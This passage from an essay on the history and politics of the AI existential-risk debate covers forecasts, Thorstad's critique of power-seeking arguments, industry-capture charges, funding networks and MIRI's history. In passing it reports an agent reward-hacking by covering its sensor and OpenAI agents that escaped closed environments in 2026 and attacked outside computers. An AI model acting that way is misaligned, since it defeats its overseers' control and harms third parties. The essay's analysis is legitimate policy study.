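The optimists' forecasts show why waiting could be sensible. Burck reports that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that he stood by this in 1964. Computers took forty years to get there. Marvin Minsky of MIT told Burck that a machine capable of reasonable conversation might exist in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard. A government that believed them would have written rules for machines that did not arrive in the 1970s as predicted, without knowing that later ones would learn from enormous quantities of text.

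In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Yet he placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond)" of the visionary fringe and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history sympathetic to work on AI's existential risks, calls his scepticism "perfectly reasonable", because the ideas then had no formal framework or observations to support them.

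That is a large concession from people on the other side, and it probably settles the question for the decades before 2000, but it does not apply to much of the period since. Burden and his co-authors date more rigorous theoretical work to the 2000s and rapid practical progress to 2012, when researchers began to train much larger neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind most modern AI. Rees himself helped found a centre at Cambridge in 2012 that studies existential risks, including those from AI.

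Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, gave the best-known defence of waiting in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody could work on the problem productively because nobody had yet set foot on the planet, but he did not claim that the problem could never arise.

The comparison to overcrowding on Mars assumes that there will be plenty of time later. Mars would take generations of arrivals and births to become crowded, and the settlers could see it coming. If an intelligence explosion is possible at all, people might have only months to prepare. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, instead compared the situation to a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they got there. His version fits better once companies are trying to build AGI, which OpenAI, founded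 in December 2015, said it wanted to do. It fits 1965 much worse, because nobody then had the means to build such a machine.

Two reports in 2016 gave governments similar advice. A panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which considered life in a North American city in 2030, found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. It said that no machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own had been built or was likely to be built soon. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* agreed with what it called the expert consensus that general AI was at least decades away, and advised that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

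The White House report also argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the long-term fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, pay for research on longer-term problems, and monitor progress towards more general AI.

Much of this advice was good. Secure computers and competent technical staff help against both ordinary accidents and a superintelligence, and none of the advice required guessing when a superintelligence would arrive. But the policies suited to these two problems overlap less than the report claimed. For example, limiting how powerful a system a company may train makes a great deal of sense if the next system might escape control, but little for a program that sorts job applications.

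Waiting and watching also requires someone to keep watching. The report came out in October 2016, and the administration that commissioned it left office three months later. Steven Mnuchin's remark about the radar screen, made two months after that, counts against leaving the subject until later.

The AI researcher Alan Bundy argued in 2017 that the real danger came from machines that were too stupid for the work people gave them, not from machines that were too intelligent. He wrote that intelligence does not run along a single line on which machines will one day overtake people, and that AI's successes were in narrow tasks. His concern is similar to Wiener's bottle factory example, and it is still a good reason to test a system before trusting it. But it is a weak reason to ignore more capable systems, since a machine can be very good at breaking into computers and still judge badly when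 to stop.

By 2023 governments had begun to talk about superintelligence, and the argument for waiting became an argument against hasty action. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) suggested that leaders ask three questions. One was whether superintelligence was diverting resources from existing problems, a charge also made by people who think the debate serves the AI industry. Another was whether it was being used to justify measures with serious drawbacks, such as more extreme restrictions on China's access to chips, or licences to train advanced systems that small companies and open-source developers would struggle to obtain. The third was whether the urgency was moving decisions into security forums that exclude civil-rights groups and less powerful countries.

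These are sensible questions to ask about a law, but they do not show that debate should wait. The worry about closed forums is a reason to debate the subject earlier and in public, because a government that first considers it in an emergency will probably do so in private.

### Whether the arguments for catastrophe are strong enough

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) makes the most careful current case against all this attention, one that does not depend on when AGI arrives. He notes that a British prime minister held a summit on existential risk from AI, that one campaign group received more than $600 million, and that California's legislature passed a bill on the subject, which the governor vetoed. He says such attention needs a correspondingly strong argument, and he thinks one of the two leading arguments falls short.

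That argument says that AI systems with many different goals will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and that some will seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that its defenders tend to run together:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
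- They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

The first claim does not establish the second, and the second does not establish the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders of the argument need to show that AI systems would lack any such restraint.

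They usually reply that training is unreliable, and Thorstad accepts that there are plenty of examples. In one, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks that no known example comes close to a catastrophic failure, and that many come from very simple systems. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

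Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can either be switched off for good or enter a building with three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. Four different rewards are randomly assigned to these four outcomes. Being switched off gets the largest reward one time in four, so the other three times an agent that cares enough about the future will avoid it. The general result is that if the futures available after one choice include a copy of those available after another, the first choice is better under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second.

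Thorstad responds by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a set of, say, nine connected states that the agent can never leave and where it harmlessly counts sheep. Nine of the twelve possible outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the largest reward lands there nine times out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents would shut themselves away and count sheep. Either this is right and the danger has an easy fix, or it is absurd and we learn little about what a real agent will do by counting arrangements of rewards.

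He thinks it tells us little, because nobody assigns an agent's goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the road than to help her, but this does not make a decently brought-up person likely to harm her. In his view, a superintelligent machine would need far less than perfect training to prefer being switched off to disempowering humanity.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem as proof of catastrophe, but a less convincing reason to reduce policy attention. Thorstad attacks the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to seek catastrophic power, while a government has reason to worry if one widely copied system might. He could answer that someone still has to explain why even one system would go that far, and his opponents have not done so to his satisfaction. The disagreement is then about the burden of proof. Regulators do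 not usually wait for proof that a reactor will melt down before they inspect it, but they do want a plausible account of how it could.

His evidence from conversation is weaker than his logic. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could explain why a plan was wrong, not that an agent will refrain from carrying one out in the middle of a long task. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their closed environments in 2026 and attacked other computers could very probably have explained why hacking is wrong. They did not try to rule the world, so their behavior does not establish the third claim, but it does show that moral knowledge does not reliably stop an agent from doing wrong.

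Thorstad's paper also leaves out much of the subject. Machines that exceed people could put most people out of work, or give their owners enormous power, without seeking any power themselves. A public debate about these possibilities would not depend on the argument he criticises.

### Which forecasts have failed

AI progress has overtaken some of the sceptics' forecasts, while others remain open.

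| Sceptical claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Samuel, in Burck: a machine cannot do such things until people understand how to instruct it | Wrong. Companies train systems to do things that nobody knows how to program by hand |
| AI100 (2016): machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely in the near future | Partly overtaken. Agents pursue assigned tasks for long stretches, but whether the goals are their own is disputed |
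| White House (2016): general AI is at least decades away | Open. One decade has passed, and the answer depends on the definition of AGI |
| O'Shaughnessy: the rising cost of training will be hard to sustain | Wrong so far. The largest companies have kept raising their spending |
| O'Shaughnessy: AI systems fabricate basic facts and cannot cope with unfamiliar events | Partly overtaken. They still make things up, but they solve many problems that are new to them |

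Samuel's mistake matters most for the older debate, because he relied on it to reassure people. He told Burck that people would stay on top, since instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine would have. Training removed that guarantee, because an engineer can now produce a program that plays Go or proves theorems far better than the engineer can, without knowing how it does so.

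O'Shaughnessy's claims are harder to judge. He wrote that companies would need new technical breakthroughs, at a minimum, before more data and computing power could keep improving their systems. Companies have since added new methods, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, so he may have been right that breakthroughs were needed but wrong to expect that this might slow progress. He also said that massive investments in self-driving vehicles had yet to pay off. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though it is unclear whether they will repay the investment.

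Bundy's description of AI as a collection of narrow successes fitted 2017 much better than it fits 2026, when a single system can write essays, program and do advanced mathematics. His warning about machines too stupid for their work still applies, since people now trust AI with far more work. Better AI does not refute Thorstad's logical objection, because a more capable agent does not necessarily want to rule, and it does not make a badly designed licensing law cheaper for a small company. A government could accept all these objections and still hold the debate, since they concern what conclusion it should reach.

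## The view that the debate serves the AI industry

Critics who think the debate serves the AI industry say that talk of superintelligence gives AI companies free advertising, distracts from present harms, and lets them take part when governments write the rules. These critics want strict rules now for systems that people already use.

### The charge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. DAIR (2023), the research institute run by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, replied three days later that the letter's "powerful digital minds" were imaginary. It listed harms the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. DAIR also objected to the language of minds because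 it makes a program seem responsible for what it does, when the people who built it are responsible.

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, developed the argument in a September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp write that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to treating superintelligence as inevitable because citizens can then ask only how to make it safe, and no longer what kinds of AI they want.

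Much of their paper attacks longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Longtermists compare actions by multiplying the number of lives at stake by the probability of saving them. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future provided humanity survives, an action that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 10¹⁰ lives on average, more than everyone alive today. By this measure, it does more good than any hospital or anti-discrimination law. Müller and Spielkamp reply that these probabilities are experts' opinions about something that has never happened, and that dignity and rights do not fit into the calculation.

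This is a fair criticism of longtermism, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. If that outcome were extinction, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive would be 400 million, without counting future generations. The 5% is only an opinion, but governments also prepare for wars and pandemics based on opinions.

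Müller and Spielkamp also argue that existential risk is a convenient worry for a company, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it does not. This leaves out the tests, licences and legal liability that frightened governments may demand, which would cost companies money long before any catastrophe.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives protect themselves in a new way, by exaggerating future dangers so that present ones look small. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law on the uses of AI that covered problems such as discrimination. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated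 a warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The sequence fits his theory, but it would also fit a politician who believed the warning and separately wanted lighter rules for European business. Some of his supporting evidence is weak too:

- He says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the extinction warning. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it, and hundreds of professors signed as well.
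- He says that American government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. The White House report of that year did mention the fear that superintelligent machines might wipe people out.
- He says Elon Musk used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted an imaginary "hyperloop" to derail a high-speed railway in California. Construction of the railway began in 2015.

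His stronger point is that none of the executives who signed the 2023 pause letter paused their own AI development. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose company had the most to lose from a pause, did not sign it.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the assumptions behind the academic literature. They found 233 entries in two scholarly databases and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and irrelevant entries. Many of these papers described AI as a rival to humans or as a conscious being, while few discussed who owns the infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil ask whether existential risks are "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

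Their review supports the complaint that this literature neglects corporate power. Their claims about politics are less convincing. They say existential risk moved to the centre of American policy partly because of the ties between Vice-President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. But Andreessen wants faster development, and Thiel has warned that the real apocalyptic threat is a world government that holds back innovation. Both men would gain if politicians ignored existential risk.

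### The money and the fellows

People suspect that the warnings serve a hidden interest largely because of who paid for them. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned Carlsmith's study of the brain, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to work on extreme AI risks by 2023.

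Some of the people who warned about AI also helped build the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute, introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, then the institute's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president.

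*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying for staff inside the American government. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that placed more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies.

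Politico also described large grants to think tanks. RAND received more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The Georgetown centre that Helen Toner helped found had received $97 million in grants, almost all its funding. Jason Matheny, who complained in 2007 that politicians did not plan far ahead, had run the Georgetown centre and now ran RAND. In September 2023 he joined a trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

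The people and organisations involved rejected the charge. Horizon said it did not choose fellows for their beliefs or send them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman called the idea that money motivated its staff or grantees "misguided", and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his philanthropic work. RAND said no funder could influence its conclusions, and the senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions.

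Politico found one document that seems to conflict with these replies. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it welcomed other views in the same document.

Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Horizon was "covertly wielding influence". That is an overstatement, because Horizon listed its fellows and their posts on its website. A former head of the congressional ethics office made a better point when he asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. A senator advised by a Horizon fellow may not know who ultimately pays the fellow's salary, or what else that donor owns.

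Supporters and critics agreed that the fellows were welcome partly because Congress had too few staff who understood technology. The Office of Technology Assessment had once given Congress publicly funded advice on the subject.

The change was faster in Britain. A government white paper in March 2023 barely mentioned existential risk, but within six months Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was talking about it in speeches and had announced an international summit. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had put money into Anthropic, became head of a new government taskforce on advanced AI. Donors linked to effective altruism funded three of the taskforce's first four partner organisations. A think tank concerned with extreme risks also arranged to lend its head of AI policy to the science department for one day a week.

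The government denied that the movement shaped its policy. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who belongs to the movement, said that think tanks like his had lobbied for years and he was not sure they had got any better at it. He thought the world had simply got worse. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had given ministers a reason to change their minds unrelated to lobbying.

This shows that the donors had access to politicians, but not how much difference they made. Müller and Spielkamp point out that a fellow joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022 and that Heinrich later became one of four senators in charge of the Senate's work on AI. But Heinrich had helped set up the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he was already interested in the subject.

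People in the funders' circle also disagree about the companies. Campos and Schiff describe a long argument over a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some people in the movement think the grant sped up a dangerous technology, while others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought a say in how the company handled safety. If the companies had bought the movement's support, its members would have little reason to argue about the grant.

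### Whether warnings distract people

The distraction charge can mean that individuals stop worrying about present harms, that newspapers stop covering them, or that governments stop acting on them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants and the third had 4,800, all in the United States. The second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

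Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate harms and another about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how serious they would be.

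The frightening headlines worked. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on concern about immediate harms was less clear:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
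| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing many hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by luck. Only the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact supports the distraction charge. Its adjusted p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fall did not recur in the larger third study.

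This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people less concerned about deepfakes or job losses. But participants can give every danger a high rating, while ministers and editors have limited time to divide among them. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following years of news coverage.

In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the evidence. It takes the experiments to count against the claim that individuals are distracted, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulation are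 diverted.

Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. They advise campaigners to talk about nearer harms, which is roughly what DAIR wanted, though for a different reason.

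### Newspapers and governments

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. A search for AI produced 318 articles, of which 74 were actually about AI. Three academics read those 74 and judged whether risk was central to the argument. They found that 31 dealt with short-term risks (concrete, current problems), 11 with long-term risks (hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity), and 32 with no risk.

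After ChatGPT appeared, articles on short-term risks increased much more than articles on long-term ones. The opposite should have happened if existential risk had crowded out discussion of present harms. The authorship does not suggest an industry campaign either. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term articles, company employees wrote one alone, and the two groups wrote two together. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, and no university computer scientist wrote any.

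One of the researchers had co-written an article called "Skrämsel om AI döljer de verkliga problemen", roughly "AI scares hide the real problems". Her colleagues coded the article to avoid a conflict of interest. She clearly sympathised with the charge that AI scares are a distraction, which makes the result more credible. But the study covered opinion pages rather than news reports, in one small country, Sweden, and ended just before Sunak's summit.

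The debate's effect on governments is harder to test. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write a 2022 White House document on rights and AI, told Politico that Congress pays attention to technology so briefly that "we get one shot". RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other problems at the same time. Both can be right, because a think tank can hire more analysts while a legislature has limited time.

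*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

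They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They agree that AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but note that tobacco and energy executives were too, without warning that their products might end the world. They point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are possible.

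One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral. It shows that critics have not proved that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its case that no distraction occurred is less convincing, because more laws against deepfakes might have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, if politicians were using future harms to avoid dealing with present ones, laws on future harms should have been easier to pass, and in California, at least, they were harder.

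The paper also contains evidence against the view that only the warnings serve companies. The people it quotes in favour of concentrating on current problems include Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta. Another executive, Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday at Sunak's summit. A company can raise existential risk to change the subject or dismiss it to avoid rules on its next model.

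### What companies and institutes asked for

If the institutes were working for the industry, their demands should match what the companies lobbied for.

| Proposal | Companies | Institutes and funders |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | Musk signed. Altman did not | The Future of Life Institute organised it |
| Licences to develop advanced AI, 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive in favour, an Anthropic co-founder against | RAND's chief executive and a senior RAND researcher in favour |
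| California's bill on catastrophic risk, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta against. Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments | The Center for AI Safety helped to draft it |

The claim of regulatory capture is strongest on licensing. Altman urged Congress to require licences for companies that develop advanced AI. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a detailed licensing plan, which he said he had shown to about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that only a few companies could cope with such a licensing system.

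Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that the rules would burden only the companies with the most powerful models and so help smaller competitors. That is true for small companies that stay small, but not for a start-up about to train its first powerful model. If a licence cost $20 million a year to obtain and keep, OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion, could easily pay, while the start-up might give up. A rule can therefore cost the leading companies money and still protect them from the rivals they most fear.

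The companies disagreed even about licensing. Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, opposed licences because they looked "like picking winners". If the licensing plan was an attempt to capture Congress, it failed, because the plan has not become law.

The California bill is evidence against the view that the debate serves the industry. An institute with a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy helped to write the bill, and most of the leading AI companies fought it. It would have required safety tests and made large developers legally liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it, partly because of the burden on the state's AI companies.

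The rival camps also make some similar demands. DAIR wanted companies to disclose their training data, and so did Toner, although her centre depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Disclosure would help people who worry about stolen artwork and people who worry about extinction, and it would not make any company's product look better.

### Slower development or a ban

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Altman agreed. Some of the companies' critics called for bans. Company heads would have had little reason to ask for slower development if their warnings were only advertising. But a slowdown can suit the leading companies because it saves them money and keeps them ahead, particularly if they help decide how fast development goes.

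A ban would take away the companies' product, so people who demand one because they fear superintelligence are not serving the companies' interests, regardless of who first made them afraid. Senator Sanders's attacks on the industry combine fear of the technology with complaints about corporate power. In 2023, DAIR had treated these two concerns as competing for the same attention.

Kayser-Bril's point that the executives who called for a pause in 2023 did not pause also needs updating, because OpenAI halted some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked outside computers. OpenAI could hardly have ignored an attack by its own systems, so the halt is little evidence of whether it would stop before an accident. A better test of the companies' sincerity is whether they accept limits that governments write and enforce, including limits that would let a competitor catch up.

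## What the Singularity Institute and its successors did

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 to build a machine smarter than people as quickly as possible, not to warn the public about one. Malo Bourgon (2024), who now runs the institute, explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it initially assumed greater intelligence brings greater morality. Given that assumption, the founders had little reason to ask for a public debate first.

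In 2001 the institute announced its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". The institute planned to do this with a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The same announcement mentions research on "Friendly AI", the institute's name for systems with benevolent goals, so its staff were already thinking about safety.

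By Bourgon's account, Yudkowsky looked into that problem, decided he had been completely wrong about intelligence and morality, and turned the institute towards safety around 2003. Documents from the time suggest a slower change. Nova's April 2004 blog post, *The Singularity Institute*, quotes the institute's website describing a non-profit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, until 2006 the institute's tax forms gave its purpose as creating a friendly, self-improving AI, and its 2013 mission statement still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human machine "as necessary". Burden et al. could not establish exactly when the aim changed.

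For years, the institute feared a badly designed superintelligence and hoped to build a good one. A small group with that plan needs programmers and donors far more than laws. In 2003, Yudkowsky told supporters that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract talent.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute founded the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel and held the conference every year from 2006 to 2012. It announced the first summit jointly with a Stanford University programme. Yudkowsky (2006) urged people to reply quickly because seats were filling up, in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*.

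Speakers at the Singularity Summit over the years included Vinge, the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Google's Peter Norvig. *Singularity Summit*, a web page by the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the usual audience at over 800. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) gives a similar number for that year's event in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. The New Atlantis (2009), a sceptical journal, described the crowd as "predominantly male, and almost exclusively nerds of various flavors".

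Eight hundred people is less than a hundredth of the estimated audience for a broadcast on the Third Programme, which carried Turing's talk in 1951. *SIAI* (2011), a review of the institute's finances, claims that recordings of the summits also reached hundreds of thousands of viewers online, but it gives no figure for how many watched a whole talk.

Time magazine ran a cover story on the singularity in February 2011, though MIRI's page calls it a front-page article and dates it to 2010. The headline gave 2045 as the year man becomes immortal, so readers encountered the subject as a story about living forever.

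The programme encouraged that kind of coverage. Of the 21 talks and panels that MIRI lists for 2010, only one has a title about making AI friendly. Others dealt with regenerating mice, the future of energy and the intelligence of animals. In all seven years, no title contains the word "government", "regulation" or "policy", and no serving politician appears among the speakers. Titles are a rough guide to what people said, but organisers who wanted to bring superintelligence to governments' attention would probably have invited someone from a government.

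Several speakers at the institute's summits later became leaders in AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn spoke in 2011 and later helped found the Future of Life Institute. Christopher Olah, who spoke in 2012 as a young Thiel Fellow, later co-founded Anthropic. The summits may not have changed anyone's plans, since people already interested in AGI had few other places to go. Still, the institute had the attention of future AI founders more than a decade before government ministers took notice.

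### A proposal to involve governments in 2007

One speaker, the sociologist and bioethicist James Hughes, did talk about governments at the San Francisco summit in September 2007. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he wanted people worried about advanced AI to "come in from the cold, from the futurist fringes" and influence public policy. He remarked that some of the audience apparently hated that sort of thing.

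Hughes thought that machines with minds and wills of their own were very likely within fifty years and probably very dangerous. He proposed several measures:

- Governments and security companies should build detectors for machine intelligence that emerges by accident or that someone releases, together with ways to stop it, much as they already tracked computer viruses.
- Experts should talk to the officials behind the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement among some 40 countries that restricts exports of weapons and of certain software and supercomputers.
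- International AI research should pay for study of its social effects. The Human Genome Project had set aside 5% of its funding for such work.
- Anyone using a system as dangerous as a car should need a licence, and perhaps only governments should own the most powerful systems.
- Countries should share the income from automated production, since machines would replace most human occupations by the middle of the century.

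He also said that some technology might have to be banned, and that delaying the singularity might sometimes be better than being dead.

Hughes described the Storm Worm to show that the problem was not purely hypothetical. This malicious program had, by some reports, taken over up to two million computers. When security researchers tried to examine it, the infected machines identified and attacked them. Hughes argued that even a program nowhere near intelligent, like this one, could defend itself in ways its victims had not expected, and that cybersecurity experts were hardly discussing what more capable software might do.

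Much of this was practical because it relied on existing agencies and agreements and did not depend on predicting when superintelligence would arrive. He also saw a problem with his detectors. The authorities would probably need powerful AI to catch powerful AI, and they might struggle to control it, as soldiers struggled to control elephants in battle.

But Hughes's certainty was open to question, since he admitted that he had started to believe in AGI when he was about twelve and had no calculations to support it. His licensing proposal also applied to nobody in 2007, because no company had the kind of system he meant. By 2023 such companies existed, and Sam Altman, who headed one, asked Congress to introduce licensing.

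Hughes also criticised his hosts. He compared some of their hopes to religious beliefs about the end of the world, and said it was magical thinking to rely on "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab". He pointed out that people who worried about nuclear war worked on arms control and diplomacy. The institute did not follow his advice for another sixteen years, although one of its researchers, Carl Shulman, presented a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions in 2009.

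### Small budgets and a new name

The institute could not have afforded a national campaign in those years. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, its staff said it spent around $500,000 a year. It had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, between a third and a half of the total. The summits roughly paid for themselves.

*SIAI*, whose writer was not affiliated with the institute but decided to donate while working on it, found a similar dependence on a few donors in earlier years. Three donors gave a combined $323,000 in 2007. In 2009 the institute reported a theft of $118,803, nearly a quarter of what it later told GiveWell it spent in a year. Raising money became easier after that. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $7.7 million over two years, more than seven times what it spent in 2011.

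In December 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology, and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion. Sources disagree on the year of the change. Burden et al. put it in 2012, and Timelines Wiki gives 2012 in one place and 2013 in another. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013, so the change came the month after the agreement.

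The sale was part of a decision to stop recruiting and concentrate on research. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its director Luke Muehlhauser wrote that it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He meant the mission of gathering enough supporters to supply qualified researchers, so he could call it accomplished even though most voters and legislators had never heard of the subject.

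MIRI therefore reduced its public outreach just as neural networks began to improve quickly. At first it worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2017 it turned to research that involved more engineering, and in 2018 it began keeping much of its research private by default. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote in December 2020 that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

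This weakens the complaint that governments refused to listen. For most of its first two decades, the best-known specialist body was not asking them to do anything in particular, and Bourgon confirms that it spent most of its time on research and on outreach to technical people. Governments can still be at fault for missing a danger that nobody lobbied them about.

### The institutes and letters that followed

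Other organizations took the subject to universities and the press. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study existential risks and other large questions about humanity's prospects, and he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) there. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, when the subject was more prominent than ever, after years of friction between the institute and the philosophy faculty.

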